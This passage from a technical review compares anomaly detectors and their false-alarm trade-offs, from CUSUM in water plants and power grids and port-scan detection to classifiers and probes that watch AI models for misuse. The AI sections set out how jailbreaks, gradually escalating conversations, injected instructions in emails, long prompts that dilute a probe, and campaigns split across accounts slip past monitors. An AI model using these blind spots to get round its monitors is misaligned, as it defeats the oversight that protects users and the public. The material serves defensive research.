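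An attacker who knew the threshold would choose a smaller change and escape. If the operator lowered the threshold, the attacker would adapt again, and the detection rate would be zero at every setting. Urbina and colleagues therefore replaced the detection rate with the amount of harm that goes undetected, and plotted it as a curve:

- The horizontal axis is the expected time between false alarms, γ. They ran the detector on attack-free data and divided the length of the run by the number of alarms.
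- The vertical axis is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause. They calculated it by searching for the most harmful input that stays below the threshold.

Each threshold gives one point. If one detector's curve lies below another's, it allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues measured such a curve on a tank in the plant. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so water spills only once the reading is 0.3 metres below the true level. They ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With the memoryless test, attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. CUSUM prevented spills at a setting with 170 minutes between false alarms.

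The 170-minute figure comes from eight hours of attack-free operation, so it is based on about three false alarms. It also means more than eight false alarms a day from one tank, which would be hard to accept in a plant with hundreds of signals. The other curves cover intervals between false alarms of only a few minutes, or about 17 minutes at most. CUSUM has a clear advantage at these settings, but few organisations could tolerate so many false alarms.

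The detector's memory mattered, and so did the quality of the model. In the acidity experiment, a pH below 5 would damage the plant's filters. An undetected attack could push the pH that low with any of the three models, but it needed more than five minutes with the best one and less than three with the other two.

Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack the utility, so they calculated how undetected false readings would have changed the recorded signals over ten minutes. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the memoryless test. Predicting a signal partly from a second signal that normally moves with it reduced the deviation further, as long as only one of the two was false.

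In the third setting, a simulation of power-grid frequency control, CUSUM did worse only when it was tuned to give a false alarm every two or three seconds. The simulation also showed that, even without a detector, a plant controller that corrected for accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of tampering with equipment, though it did not help against false sensor readings.

No single test setting measures both false alarms and attack detection well. Recorded data from a working plant gives the most realistic false alarms, but nobody can safely attack the plant. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms are only as realistic as its simulated noise. A test plant falls between the two.

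### Slow changes in power grids

CUSUM needs the attack to keep showing up in the residuals, which may not happen if the model learns from recent readings. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), Hoque, Sharif and colleagues compared two tests on a simulated grid, both with a 5% false-alarm target. One forecast the grid's state from its recent trend and applied CUSUM to the forecast errors. The other learned which combinations of values are normal and measured how far the current state departed from them.

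The test input was a slow ramp in the estimated state. The combination test detected the ramp in every trial at speeds down to 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected the ramp in 48% of trials, while CUSUM detected it in 14%. CUSUM did badly because the forecast adapted to the ramp, so the errors shrank back to their normal size and CUSUM had little to accumulate. The theory predicts this danger when a baseline is updated. The combination test does not depend on the speed of a change, but a slower ramp has probably moved less by the end of a trial.

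CUSUM can also need more upkeep than other detectors. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found that, in a simulated plant, CUSUM's allowance needed recalibrating whenever the noise level changed, while a competing detector needed only a new threshold.

Physical laws can limit false readings that a detector misses. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb, 2025) simulated a grid with 39 junctions and set two detectors, CUSUM and chi-squared, to one false alarm per 1,000 samples. Without an attack, the typical error in the estimated state was about 0.3. Undetected false readings raised it to about 1.3 with CUSUM and 1.56 with chi-squared. When the false readings also had to satisfy the power-flow equations, the error was only 0.4 with CUSUM but still 1.3 with chi-squared.

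A check against those equations also needs a tolerance to limit false alarms. In normal operation, noise and changing demand made the simulated grid violate the equations by 0.22 on average. A tolerance below 0.22 would cause false alarms, while at a tolerance of 0.6 the error from an undetected attack rose sharply.

Albustami and colleagues also compared a single CUSUM test on all 58 measurements with a separate test for each measurement. With 50 false measurements, the error was about 2 for the combined test and 0.5 for the separate tests. They warn that separate tests are likely to raise more false alarms, so the gap would probably narrow if both methods had the same false-alarm budget. Each attack lasted only 15 seconds, so these results are better evidence about persistent harm than about slow harm.

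*Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) simulated a ramp of false readings that would take a power grid's true frequency below 59.5 hertz, low enough to damage equipment, in about 61 seconds. The ramp did not trigger the control centre's fixed limits, but two of the detectors tested found it after 2.0 and 7.6 seconds. Higher thresholds reduced false positives but slowed detection. An operator who has about a minute to respond can accept some delay.

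In all these industrial studies, the researchers designed the attacks themselves and usually assumed an intruder with complete knowledge of the plant. The results show how much harm a detector would allow under known physics, but not how often real intruders are that patient or well informed.

### Slow port scans

Network scans are common enough for researchers to test detectors on real ones. In a port scan, a machine tries to connect to many addresses on a network to find services an attacker might break into. Some scanners make hundreds of attempts a minute, and others only a few an hour.

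The simplest detectors count attempts within a time window. Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, by default flagged any machine that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. A machine that tries one address every ten minutes never gets beyond a count of one. A longer window would catch it but would also flag more harmless machines that contact many addresses, such as search engine crawlers.

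*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) replaced the window with a running total of evidence. Scanners try addresses without a list of which are in use, so most of their attempts fail. The test counts only a machine's first attempt to reach each new address. It assumes that 80% of these attempts succeed for harmless machines and 20% for scanners, which makes a scanner's attempt four times as likely to fail and a quarter as likely to succeed. The test therefore starts each machine's likelihood ratio at 1, multiplies it by four after each failure and divides it by four after each success.

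The statistician Abraham Wald had shown how to calculate the stopping points from the acceptable error rates. Jung and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless machines and wanted to detect 99% of scanners. The test therefore classifies a machine as a scanner when the ratio reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99, and as harmless when it falls to 1/99. Three failures in a row raise the ratio to 64 and four raise it to 256, so a machine counts as a scanner once its failures outnumber its successes by four.

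This rule does not depend on the time between attempts. A machine that tries one address every ten minutes and always fails would trigger an alarm on its fourth attempt, half an hour after its first. Stricter error settings delay detection only slightly, as in Lorden's formula. Allowing false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless machines would raise the required lead from four failures to five.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of recorded traffic from each of two research laboratories. They compared it with Snort and Bro. Both laboratories used Bro, a detector that flagged a machine after it had tried 20 addresses. The table gives the results for the larger site, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

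| Detector | Known scanners flagged (of 121) | Suspected scanners flagged (of 692) | Harmless machines flagged (of 2,811) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 121 | 659 | 30 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 0 |
| Snort | 63 | 28 | 57 |

The sequential test needed about four attempts on average to flag a scanner, against 14 for Snort and 21 for Bro. It raised fewer false alarms than Snort and missed fewer scanners. The comparison with Bro is less fair, because Bro raised no false alarms and could have caught more scanners if it had been set to flag them after fewer attempts. The sequential test's false positive rate was 1.1%, close to its 1% setting, and nearly all the false positives were web crawlers or proxies passing on other people's traffic.

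The high detection rate for suspected scanners is partly due to how Jung and colleagues chose them. They had no independent record of which machines were scanning, so they labelled a machine as suspect if at least 80% of the addresses it tried failed to respond. The detection test also uses failed connections to identify scanners, and they described their argument as "nearly circular". The suspects did resemble known attackers in how many unused addresses they tried, which supports the argument.

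The results also leave out machines that contacted fewer than four addresses, which is too few for the test to reach a decision. At Berkeley, this excluded about 54,000 of the 55,000 suspects. Some may have been slow scanners whose later attempts fell outside the recording, and others may never have returned, but one day of traffic is not enough to tell them apart. To catch a machine that makes one attempt a day, a monitor would have to keep a record of it for at least three days, and Berkeley received traffic from about 191,000 outside machines in one day.

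Even with enough memory, the test depends on harmless visitors usually connecting successfully. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) returned to the problem in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* because many networks now have computers and services that come and go. If harmless visitors succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, with the test's settings unchanged, a harmless visitor's chance of eventually being flagged would rise from 0.4% to about 17%.

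Better detection caused a different problem at Berkeley, which automatically blocked the scanners that Bro found. The sequential test found nearly 14,000 scanners in a day, including machines that were probably spreading worms, against Bro's 122, and the blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day. True alarms would have overwhelmed its capacity, although people who set monitoring budgets often assume that harm is too rare for such alarms to use much of it. Jung and colleagues suggested that the site might have to decide which scanners to block and leave some of the slower ones alone.

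## Experiments with monitors of AI misuse

A program can detect a port scanner by counting its failed connections. Harmful conversations with a chatbot have no sign that is as easy to count, so AI developers use a second model to score conversations. Most experiments with these monitors have tested them on harm that appears within one conversation, but a few have tested them on harm spread over many.

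### How a model scores a conversation

Some monitors are classifiers, language models that developers have trained on labelled examples to output the probability that a text is harmful. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to rate a transcript, often from 1 to 10. A third kind, the probe, is a small formula that turns the monitored model's internal activations into a score. Probes need almost no extra compute because the model has already computed those activations. If the AI system is an agent that can send emails or run code, the transcript includes its actions and the monitor scores them too.

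Developers usually choose the threshold as Gao described, by fixing a false positive rate and then finding the highest detection rate it allows. They have plenty of ordinary traffic on which to measure false positives, but examples of harm are scarce and attackers keep changing their methods. The false positive rate also does not depend on how common harm is, unlike the share of alarms that are real. Researchers studying protocols for controlling untrusted AI models also measure safety under a fixed review budget.

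Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method in an early system against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers trained to recognise requests for help with chemical weapons. One scored the user's message. The other rescored the model's answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the answer if the score crossed a threshold. Because the system blocked text automatically, its false-alarm budget depended on how many wrongful refusals users would accept rather than how many alarms staff could review.

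Sharma and colleagues set three limits before choosing the thresholds. The system could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single-message prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on WildChat's longer conversations, and at most 5 points on a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. Of the threshold pairs that met these limits, they chose the one that detected the most jailbreak attempts.

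With those thresholds, the protected model refused 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. An earlier prototype, tuned to stop as many attacks as possible, had refused about 44% of user traffic.

The average rate hid large differences between users. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. On real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% that the model would have answered, about nine times the increase for users in general. A threshold that suits the average user may therefore be unacceptable to a research chemist. Raising it for chemists would widen the range of harmful requests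 that go undetected in the traffic where they are hardest to tell from ordinary work. Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on the benchmark questions at the same level of robustness, so better models can solve part of the problem.

### A cheap stage and a costly stage

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes their successor, which uses most of its computation on a small part of the traffic. A probe scores every exchange between user and model. If the score passes a low threshold, a trained classifier also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. On a month of production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system cost about a fortieth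 as much as running a single large classifier on every exchange.

A false alarm in the first stage uses only some computing time, so developers can set that stage's threshold low. Only false alarms in the final decision count against the false-alarm budget. Suppose the first stage flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, while the second flags 90% and 1%. If their errors are independent, the two stages together flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful exchanges and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of harmless ones.

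*Agentic Security* (2026) expresses the gain as a likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio is 18 for the first stage and 90 for the second, which multiply to 1,620 for the pair. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, about 14% of the pair's alarms are real, compared with 0.2% for the first stage alone and 0.9% for the second alone.

The multiplication works only if the stages fail on different inputs. Two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and if their failures overlap completely, the second stage adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, which probably explains why combining the probe and classifier worked well.

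Two stages help less with harm that looks nearly ordinary. In the normal-curve example from the start, a single threshold with a 0.05% false positive rate catches 76% of events with a shift of 4 and 1.1% of events with a shift of 1. Two independent stages with false positive rates of 5% and 1%, and the same shifts in both, would catch 94% and 2.4% of these events. About three quarters of the events with a shift of 1 never reach the second stage, however good it is. OpenAI avoids some of these losses with a first stage that checks only whether the topic is sensitive, such as biology, so a subtle request on that topic still reaches the second stage.

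Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of a set of dangerous questions. The testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. One finding is too few to establish how much better the new system is. The false positive rates are better established. Two of the systems had thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. Gao's thresholds, by contrast, produced nearly twice as many false alarms as planned, so a developer has to check the rate on live traffic.

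Google built a similar system for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It also cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model alone.

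Kramár and colleagues chose their probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors rather than by fixing a false-alarm budget. In that sum, a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. They gave false positives on harmless questions about security less weight than misses, because they considered an occasional mistake there acceptable. The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

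| Type of prompt | Flagged by probe | Flagged by language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Harmful: short requests | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Harmful: conversations that escalate over several turns | 73.8% | 86.5% |

The probe missed 26% of the escalating conversations, three times its miss rate for short requests. Another probe missed only 5% of the escalating conversations but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. Gradual escalation causes a monitor to either miss more misuse or raise more false alarms, even within a single conversation.

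Long prompts cause a related problem. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text detected less than 1% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmful passage contributed little to the average. A probe that used the highest scores in the text detected all of them, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, since every extra token is another chance of a high score. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It detected 97% of these attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. A short window works well when the harm is concentrated in one passage, but it would help much less if every passage were only slightly suspicious.

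### The Oxford benchmark

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether and when a monitor raises an alarm. The Oxford researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of small requests. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The rest are harmless or show the agent refusing.

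The experiments compared the detection rates of 17 monitor configurations, each with a false positive rate of at most 10%. Each harmful transcript had a marked window, from the agent's first harmful step to the action that achieved the overall goal, and a monitor got credit for timing only if its first alarm fell inside that window. The table shows results for harm spread over several requests, with the same language model behind each monitor.

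| What the monitor rates | AUROC | Detection rate | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The overall intent of the conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another step has extracted | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Memory of earlier messages in a conversation raised the detection rate from 78% to well over 90%. But even the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. Choosing the threshold on separate data would have lowered these timing figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

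Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm can be valuable if the system only watches the user more closely afterwards, but a reviewer who has to decide immediately may see nothing but preparation and dismiss it. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early alarms and found that many concerned steps that did no direct harm, while one came before anything harmful had appeared. The definition of the window also made some alarms count as too early. The monitor that rated overall intent often raised its alarm on the user's request just before the agent's first harmful step, so the alarm did not count as timely. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they compared.

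Refusals made false alarms more common. With most of the language models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused just before what would have been its first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did no harm. A security team might still want to know who made the request, but it would need reviewers for those alarms as well.

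The 10% budget is also generous, at 200 times the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 system flagged production queries. A detection rate of 94% on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what the same monitor would detect in use. The benchmark also could not measure detection at Anthropic's rate, because only about 525 harmless transcripts were available for testing the monitors on multi-step harm. A single false alarm among them is a rate of 0.19%, which already exceeds Anthropic's.

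Some monitors cannot meet a small false-alarm budget at any threshold. Suppose a monitor rates transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless ones a 10. Even the strictest threshold, which raises an alarm only at 10, has a false positive rate of 3%. The monitor therefore cannot meet a 1% budget, even if its AUROC is high.

This happened in the benchmark on transcripts with malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The monitor that rated overall intent could not get its false positive rate below 63%, and a similar one could not get below 86%. Both had an AUROC close to 0.5, so they were poor at this task in any case. A better monitor can have the same problem at a stricter budget. If it gave the top score to only 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts, it could not meet a 0.05% budget.

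For most of their models, Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings of each message, which gives more possible thresholds. Averaging does not help when a harmless message is rated 10 all five times. Long transcripts make the problem worse, because one message rated 10 is enough to raise an alarm for the whole transcript. Probes and trained classifiers usually give finer scores, so fewer cases tie for the highest score.

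The transcripts limit how far the results apply, because one AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all their tools. Another model marked where the first harmful step occurred. When a different model repeated the marking on 40 transcripts, the two models chose exactly the same message about two thirds of the time. The detection rates are therefore more dependable than the timing figures.

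### Memory across sessions and accounts

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a stateful monitor, which keeps a record of what each user has obtained in earlier sessions. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model marks which of these components the AI system has supplied, and the monitor adds them to the user's record. It raises an alarm when the record contains a large enough share of the components on any list.

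Magnet detected 75.0% of the attacks, while a monitor that scored each session separately detected 44.6%. The comparison did not use the same false positive rate for both monitors. Of the per-session monitor's alarms, 96.2% were real, and Magnet's other results imply that about 95.5% of its alarms were. If exactly half of the 336 test scenarios were harmless, the per-session monitor raised 3 false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios (1.8%) and Magnet raised 6 (3.6%). Some of Magnet's advantage may therefore come from a higher false positive rate, but there were too few false alarms to say how much.

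At the same rates, only about 2% of Magnet's alarms would be correct if 1 user in 1,000 were an attacker. Magnet's records also never shrink, so a legitimate user who works in a sensitive field for years might eventually collect enough marks to raise an alarm, although adding harmless sessions made little difference in the test. CUSUM avoids a similar problem by subtracting a little after each ordinary event.

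Giving a monitor the full log of past sessions is not necessarily best. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a language model given the full log did badly on the hardest cases, as did one that scored each session alone. The same model kept its detection rate when it received only a small selection of the most surprising messages. Isak and Dressman tested a similar selection method, which detected 72.0% of attacks, close to Magnet's figure, but held up less well in one of their stress tests.

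Magnet connects sessions only if they belong to the same account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that also connects activity across accounts. It works on each request as it arrives:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
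3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the evidence is strong enough, a second language model reviews the most suspicious entries in the cluster, from all accounts, and allows or refuses the request.

The second model reviews a request in two cases. In the first, the request's own score is high, but not high enough to justify refusing it outright. In the second, the k highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold set on separate data, and at least k earlier entries exceed a minimum score. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore lead to a review even if none would alone. Few requests need this step, and about 99% of traffic had nearly the same delay as under the standard monitor.

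Comparing new requests with cluster centres is a practical way to decide which events belong together, which the theory in the earlier sections treated as known. Unlike in CUSUM, harmless requests never lower the sum in the evidence rule. As a cluster grows, more harmless requests score high by chance, so a busy cluster may need a higher threshold than a quiet one.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattack campaigns in harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents. A refusal of any request counted as an alarm.

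| Harmless traffic per unit of harmful traffic | Monitor | False positive rate (conversations) | Detection rate (campaigns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 2.4–3.1% | 81–87% |
| 10 | Standard | 2.7% | 75% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.5% | 66% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.5% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 4.3% | 85% |
| 100 | Standard | 9.0% | 85% |

The stateful monitor did better in both settings. Its detection rate fell from 81–87% to 66% when there was more harmless traffic, but much of that fall comes from the stricter limit on false positives. Comparing false positive rates at similar detection rates is a better way to measure the effect of the extra traffic. Detecting 85% of campaigns required a false positive rate of 4.3% in the busier setting, compared with about 3% for similar detection in the quieter one.

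The stateful monitor also raised alarms earlier. At the 85% setting, 99% of campaigns completed at most about 25 harmful steps before an alarm or the end of the campaign. With a standard monitor that detected 68% of campaigns, that limit was 37 steps.

Counting a campaign as detected after a single refusal inflates both monitors' detection rates, because some alarms have little to do with recognising the campaign. If each conversation has a 2.7% chance of a false alarm, a campaign of ten conversations has about a 24% chance of raising at least one by chance. The comparison between the monitors remains useful because both benefit from this.

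Brown and colleagues then gave six testers full access to the monitor's workings for two months. The testers found that related requests were sometimes split between neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous entries could stay in memory long enough to cause many false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consult several related clusters at once, remove duplicates and pass on only the most suspicious entries. The exercise also showed that the monitor caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because people tended to try variations of the same jailbreak in new sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

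### The same rates at production scale

On a service with 1,000,000 harmless conversations a day, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag 15,000 of them. A team that had to review every alarm and could manage 50 a day would need a rate 300 times lower. If the system automatically refused flagged requests instead, all 15,000 conversations would include a wrongful refusal. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, about 500 would. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Brown and colleagues used a deliberately strict policy that prohibited even the hacking exercises found in security competitions.

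The base rate would change as well. The test had 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and at that ratio up to 40% of the flagged conversations could have been harmful. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 belonged to a campaign, fewer than 1% of flagged conversations would be harmful, even if the monitor flagged every harmful one.

Brown and colleagues did not report detection at much lower false positive rates, but the normal-curve model, fitted to their results for the busier setting, gives rough estimates. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the stateful monitor would detect about 27% of campaigns and the standard monitor about 17%. At 0.005%, the rate that 50 daily reviews allow, the figures would be about 11% and 6%. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the tested range, and real scores could behave quite differently at the extremes.

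The estimates also assume that clustering works as well in heavier traffic, which is doubtful. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. Their busier test mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. On a service with 1 million conversations a day, a month-long campaign of the same size would be scattered among 30 million conversations, and the monitor would have to keep the campaign's traces in memory throughout.

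## Records of security alerts and detection rules

Security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' computers and networks for intruders, have monitored live traffic for decades. Their records show how many alarms people face in practice and how they respond. Organisations rarely release these records because doing so would reveal what their defenders can and cannot see, so much of the public evidence comes from one research centre, some interviews and shared collections of detection rules.

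### Four years of alerts at one centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. Its network monitor averaged about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and just under 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. The team's full load was higher, because other tools also sent it alerts that the researchers could not obtain.

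Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause of alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks, mostly scans | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct matches on legitimate activity | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Analysts call a correct match on legitimate activity a benign trigger. For example, the centre hired a company to test its security, and the monitor correctly detected the company's scan of the network. Such tests caused about 2.7 million alerts, and faults in the logging system caused another 2.6 million. Benign triggers count as false alarms here because the events were harmless, even though the rules worked as intended.

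The 0.01% is a share of alerts, and the 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks. One attack, a break-in through a misconfigured database in November 2021, produced 1,101 of them. Without it, successful attacks would account for 13 alerts, or about one in 1.1 million. Some of the unknown alerts may come from attacks that nobody recognised.

The figure also isn't the monitor's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless connections that raised an alert. That rate was probably well under 1%, because the centre's log of network connections is several orders of magnitude larger than its alert log. Nearly all the alarms could still be false because harmless connections far outnumber attacks, which is Axelsson's base-rate argument.

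In the later period, an automatic system handled 45% of the alerts by blocking their sources, which left about 13,800 a day for people. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating investigations at another operations centre, puts the time to investigate one serious alert at 10 to 20 minutes. At ten minutes each, nine analysts working eight-hour days could investigate 432 alerts a day, or about 3% of those left for people. The team would have to handle the rest in bulk or ignore them.

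The median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day, although some report well over 10,000, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work. Part of the difference depends on whether alerts are counted before or after filtering. The centre in *SherAgent* had thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025, and hundreds still needed a person after filtering. Size also explains only part of the difference. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) compares two clients of one monitoring company, a large educational institution and a mid-sized IT firm. The institution had about ten times as many internal network addresses but more than fifty times as many alerts.

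### Which attacks the alerts revealed

Yang and colleagues also had the centre's reports on 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The network monitor detected seven, mostly through conspicuous activity after the break-in, such as scanning other machines or sending spam. It missed a theft of credentials, a small theft of data, a small batch of phishing emails and a case of cryptocurrency mining. The team learned of these from account holders or other people and tools.

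Quiet attacks were missed more often, as the theory predicts, but the threshold was not clearly the cause. In all four missed cases the attacker used a valid account, and the centre's researchers log in from around the world. The network traffic may have contained too little evidence to raise an alarm at any practical threshold. A miss can also result from a missing rule. After the mining case, the team wrote a rule for that behaviour, and it caught a later case. Seven out of 11 is not a reliable detection rate, because the 11 include only attacks that someone eventually found.

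A monitor with a longer memory might have helped in the database break-in. On five separate days about a month earlier, the attacker's address had scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines, including the server the attacker later broke into. Each scan raised an alert, but the signals were too weak to attract attention. The break-in itself raised no alert. The next one came when the compromised server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, and an analyst recognised the attack about three and a half hours later.

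A stateful monitor could have linked the five early alerts by address, but it would also have linked a lot of harmless activity. The most persistent apparent attacker in the records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

### What analysts can report

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres, most of them in the UK. The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst at a firm that monitors other organisations' networks. Survey answers varied widely. One participant found 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. These figures are all shares of alarms, not false positive rates.

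Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the alarms in the 99% were benign triggers. One interviewee described a customer that sold a product called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale raised an alarm.

Interviews are good evidence of how staff understand alarms and decide what to do with them. One interviewee described reviewing past alarms with customers to find out which ones they would rather not receive, which is a way of negotiating a false-alarm budget. But the interviews are weak evidence of how common false alarms are, because the researchers recruited people through senior managers they already knew, and the participants reported their own impressions.

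Staff are even less able to report what their tools miss. In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts deal with false alarms every day, but they learn of a missed attack only if something else reveals it.

### How a detection rule acquires an exclusion

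A detection rule describes a suspicious pattern, and software raises an alarm for each log record that matches it. Security staff from many organisations share such rules in a public collection called Sigma. One Sigma rule flags the deletion or disabling of important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus program. Defender removes and re-creates its own tasks when it upgrades, so each upgrade raised a false alarm.

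In December 2022 a maintainer solved this by adding an exclusion, so the rule now ignores changes made by a computer's own account, as opposed to a person's. The fix was quick and sensible, but it applies to all seven groups of tasks in the rule at all times, while the original problem involved only Defender's tasks during an upgrade. The exclusion also has no expiry date.

*The Exclusion Ratchet*, by Sudaroli Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, measures how often maintainers add such exclusions and how long they last. It uses histories of Sigma rules that Long and Evans (2026) assembled in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. Of 4,204 rules, 2,355 had at least one change to their detection logic. The histories contain 8,234 such changes over a little more than nine years, up to April 2026.

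The test for narrowing compares a rule before and after each revision, using three counts:

- E is the number of conditions that exclude something.
- V is the number of values in those conditions, since one condition can list several programs.
- S is the number of conditions that describe what the rule looks for, leaving out any that match everything.

A revision narrows the rule if S does not rise and either E rises or E stays the same and V rises. The condition on S leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new events and add an exclusion to make the extension usable. A withdrawal is the reverse, with fewer exclusions and no increase in S. Counting values catches the 503 narrowings that only added an entry to an existing list, which a comparison of the rule's structure would miss.

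### Exclusions added and withdrawn

By this test, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The average net number of exclusions added per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection does not explain the increase. The 1,642 revisions that added exclusions were concentrated in 524 rules, and about 78% of the revised rules had none.

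The imbalance does not seem typical of rule editing. Long and Evans found that 23.5% of Sigma revisions added a condition joined by "and", while 24.6% removed one. They also used a language model to infer the purpose of each revision, and found that roughly a quarter to a third of rules alternated between widening coverage and reducing false alarms. Both findings can be true because a maintainer can widen a rule by adding patterns while leaving its old exclusions in place.

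Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could track 1,584 of the exclusions, and maintainers had removed 203 of them by the end of the data. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for exclusions still in force when the data ended, they estimated that 96.6% remained in force after one month, 89.9% after one year and 86.7% after three years. The other 58 exclusions had no measurable duration. Even if maintainers had removed all of those immediately, the three-year figure would be about 84%.

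Some exclusions only appeared to have been removed. One rule, which watches for programs that handle Windows backup copies, had gained 27 exclusions. Of these, 24 were still in force, and maintainers had only respelled the other three. The same rule has excluded everything in the standard program folders since October 2022. According to a comment in the rule, each organisation should replace those folders with the specific applications it uses, but the published version still excludes the whole folders.

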